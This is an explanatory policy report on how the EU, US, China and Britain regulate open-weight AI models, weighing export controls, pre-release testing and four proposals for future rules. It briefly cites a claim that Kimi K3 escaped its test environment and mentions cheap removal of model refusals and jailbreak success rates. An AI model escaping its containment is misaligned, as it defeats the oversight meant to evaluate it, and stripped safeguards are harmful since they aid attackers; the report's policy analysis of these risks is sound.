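Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

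A recall order would do little about copies people had already downloaded. The Commission would also have trouble holding the people who modify those copies responsible. Its 2025 guidelines generally treat someone as the provider of a modified model only if modifying it took more than a third of the original's training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Commission's most useful power is therefore to demand evidence before publication, when a developer can still change its plans. The Act covers any developer, wherever based, that offers a model in the EU, but a fine is a weaker threat to a company with little business there. If such a company ignored an order, the Commission could make the model harder for European businesses to use, but this would not take it away from criminals.

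### American policy since 2024

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the federal government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It had found that the models' abilities and effects on society were hard to extrapolate from the available evidence. It suggested tracking "leading indicators", such as the abilities of the best closed models, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

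Organizations that submitted comments to NTIA estimated that this would take from about six months to a year and a half, though Meta doubted that anyone could give a general figure. Monitoring was still a sensible response to such poor evidence, provided that the government could act once an indicator showed danger.

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for NTIA's report. That month, the outgoing Biden administration had issued export controls on some model weights. The controls excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A developer might therefore have needed a license to send powerful weights to a foreign customer but not to publish them. The Trump administration dropped the controls in May 2025.

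Concern about cyber attacks led the government to return to the subject in 2026. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval for publishing a model. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could pose a serious biological risk without coming under the order.

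Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went much further with two closed models, telling Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and promoted it as a model any company could run on its own hardware, according to Lawfare.

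CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished the voluntary testing framework in early August. The administration did not publish it. Officials told American companies that the framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

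Accounts of the exclusion differ. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the framework leaves out open-weight models generally. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a narrower clause, under which nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them. Under that clause, an American developer could still submit a model for testing before publishing its weights. The framework's text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

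Excluding Chinese models probably changes little in practice. Moonshot could have ignored a voluntary American program, and CAISI can test a Chinese model once it is available, as it did with K3. Excluding American open-weight models would matter more, because those models could be tested while their developers can still withhold the weights.

Congress has concentrated on competition with China. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and assess the risks of open models from foreign adversaries. The bill was introduced on August 27 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026) and passed a House subcommittee on September 1 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have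 to reintroduce it.

The Commerce Department would have to examine whether foreign models create biological, chemical, nuclear or other security threats, and publish the findings. These could help defenders, though often only after a model's release. Evans' summary mentions no similar assessment of American models. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but attackers can misuse American models as easily as Chinese ones.

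In November, officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. House committees also published a report on the subject. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about specific risks but praises its recommendation that the United States support its own open models. Disclosure might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not affect criminals, because they would not disclose which models they use.

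California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they deploy such a model, but they don't need the state's approval. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so it covers publishing weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

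### China and Britain

China's government is best placed to control releases by Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, but it has also gained the most from their openness. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, but also warned about how AI was advancing. The Wire China argues that openness has suited Beijing and the country's AI industry until now, but that limits may now be necessary.

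China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance, not a licensing law. Companies have set the clearest limits on openness. For example, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Moonshot removed cyber material from K3.1 Pro's training data. A company can drop such limits if a rival gains an advantage by ignoring them.

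Britain has one of the most experienced government testing bodies but no law aimed at open-weight models. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill that year, but the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill for frontier models.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In the July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights, the companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use so they can detect and simulate attacks and prepare a response, according to CBS News. The companies also warned that "premature restrictions" could weaken competition or drive innovation overseas. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei argued in reply that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a biological weapon from publicly available information, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

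Both sides have money at stake, though their arguments still deserve an answer. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, sells more chips if more companies run their own models, while Anthropic makes its money selling access to closed ones. The companies' case is strongest for cyber attacks, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. It is weaker for biology, since nobody can make people immune to a new disease within a few weeks. Amodei's point also weakens the argument that a model adds little risk when its facts are already on the internet, since a novice may need help to apply them.

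### Four proposals for the next rules

The simplest proposal is to have no special rules for open weights. The White House told Reuters in November that it had a policy of "strong support" for open-weight models. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Having no special rules avoids blocking safe models on weak evidence, but it lets each developer decide how much uncertainty everyone else must accept. It also treats domestic and foreign releases alike, because it restricts neither.

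Supporters of this approach can fairly point out that American limits wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Just Security makes the related argument that export controls may buy time but can't determine who leads in AI when researchers around the world share and adapt models. Buying time can still be valuable if defenders use it and no equally dangerous model is about to appear elsewhere.

Amodei wants mandatory government safety reviews of open and closed models before release. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues for including open models in the federal review, citing researchers' claim that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though without breaking into any outside system. Mandatory tests would at least produce evidence about models whose developers would prefer not to test them. They would also give the government time to examine a model before its weights spread.

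A review needs enough time and a rule for inconclusive results. Suppose a regulator will allow a model only if it completes K3's simulated attack in less than 10% of attempts. Ten attempts with one success are too few to show whether the model meets that limit. If the true rate is near 10%, testers need about 140 attempts to estimate it to within five percentage points. The test would cost roughly $400,000 to $700,000, based on van Adrichem and colleagues' estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt for a frontier model. A government could afford this for a few important models, but the law would still need a rule for whether the developer may publish when the estimate's margin of error includes 10%.

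A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have required some AI developers to disclose which risks they assessed and what they found before releasing a model, but not to get government approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these rules would have applied to developers that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance every six months. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The disclosure and audit rules wouldn't have covered a developer with less revenue, even if it published equally dangerous weights.

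A third proposal ties access to capability, as in the tiers Özcan and colleagues recommend. This would require less from developers of weak models than reviewing every release. But the capability limit has to include a safety margin, and a developer whose model is near the limit has a reason to test less thoroughly. A government would therefore need independent testers, or at least access to the weights and the results of any fine-tuning.

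Foreign releases are a bigger problem for capability limits than for voluntary tests, because domestic developers that obey a limit give up capabilities that foreign competitors may keep. A government can put some pressure on foreign models after release. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. One chokepoint might be the companies with enough hardware to host the largest models. Pressuring those companies would do little about a model that runs on a single processor.

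The fourth proposal offers developers protection from antitrust law in return for openness. The leading American companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

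This proposal is to counter foreign releases by offering competing American models. It cites a 2025 CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. That difference matters to a business that needs a reliable product, but much less to an attacker who can remove the safeguards from either country's model. A better American model also wouldn't prevent a foreign developer from publishing a more dangerous one.

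The safe harbor handles uncertainty only as well as its risk evaluation does. The institute accepts that the models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and thinks the range that meets both conditions may be narrow. A regular schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model on time, much as Moonshot's promised date limited the value of testing K3. The law could reduce that pressure by letting a company keep its antitrust protection if its model fails the evaluation and it publishes a safer one instead.

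Congress may reopen these choices in 2027, after Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. A business group, Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.
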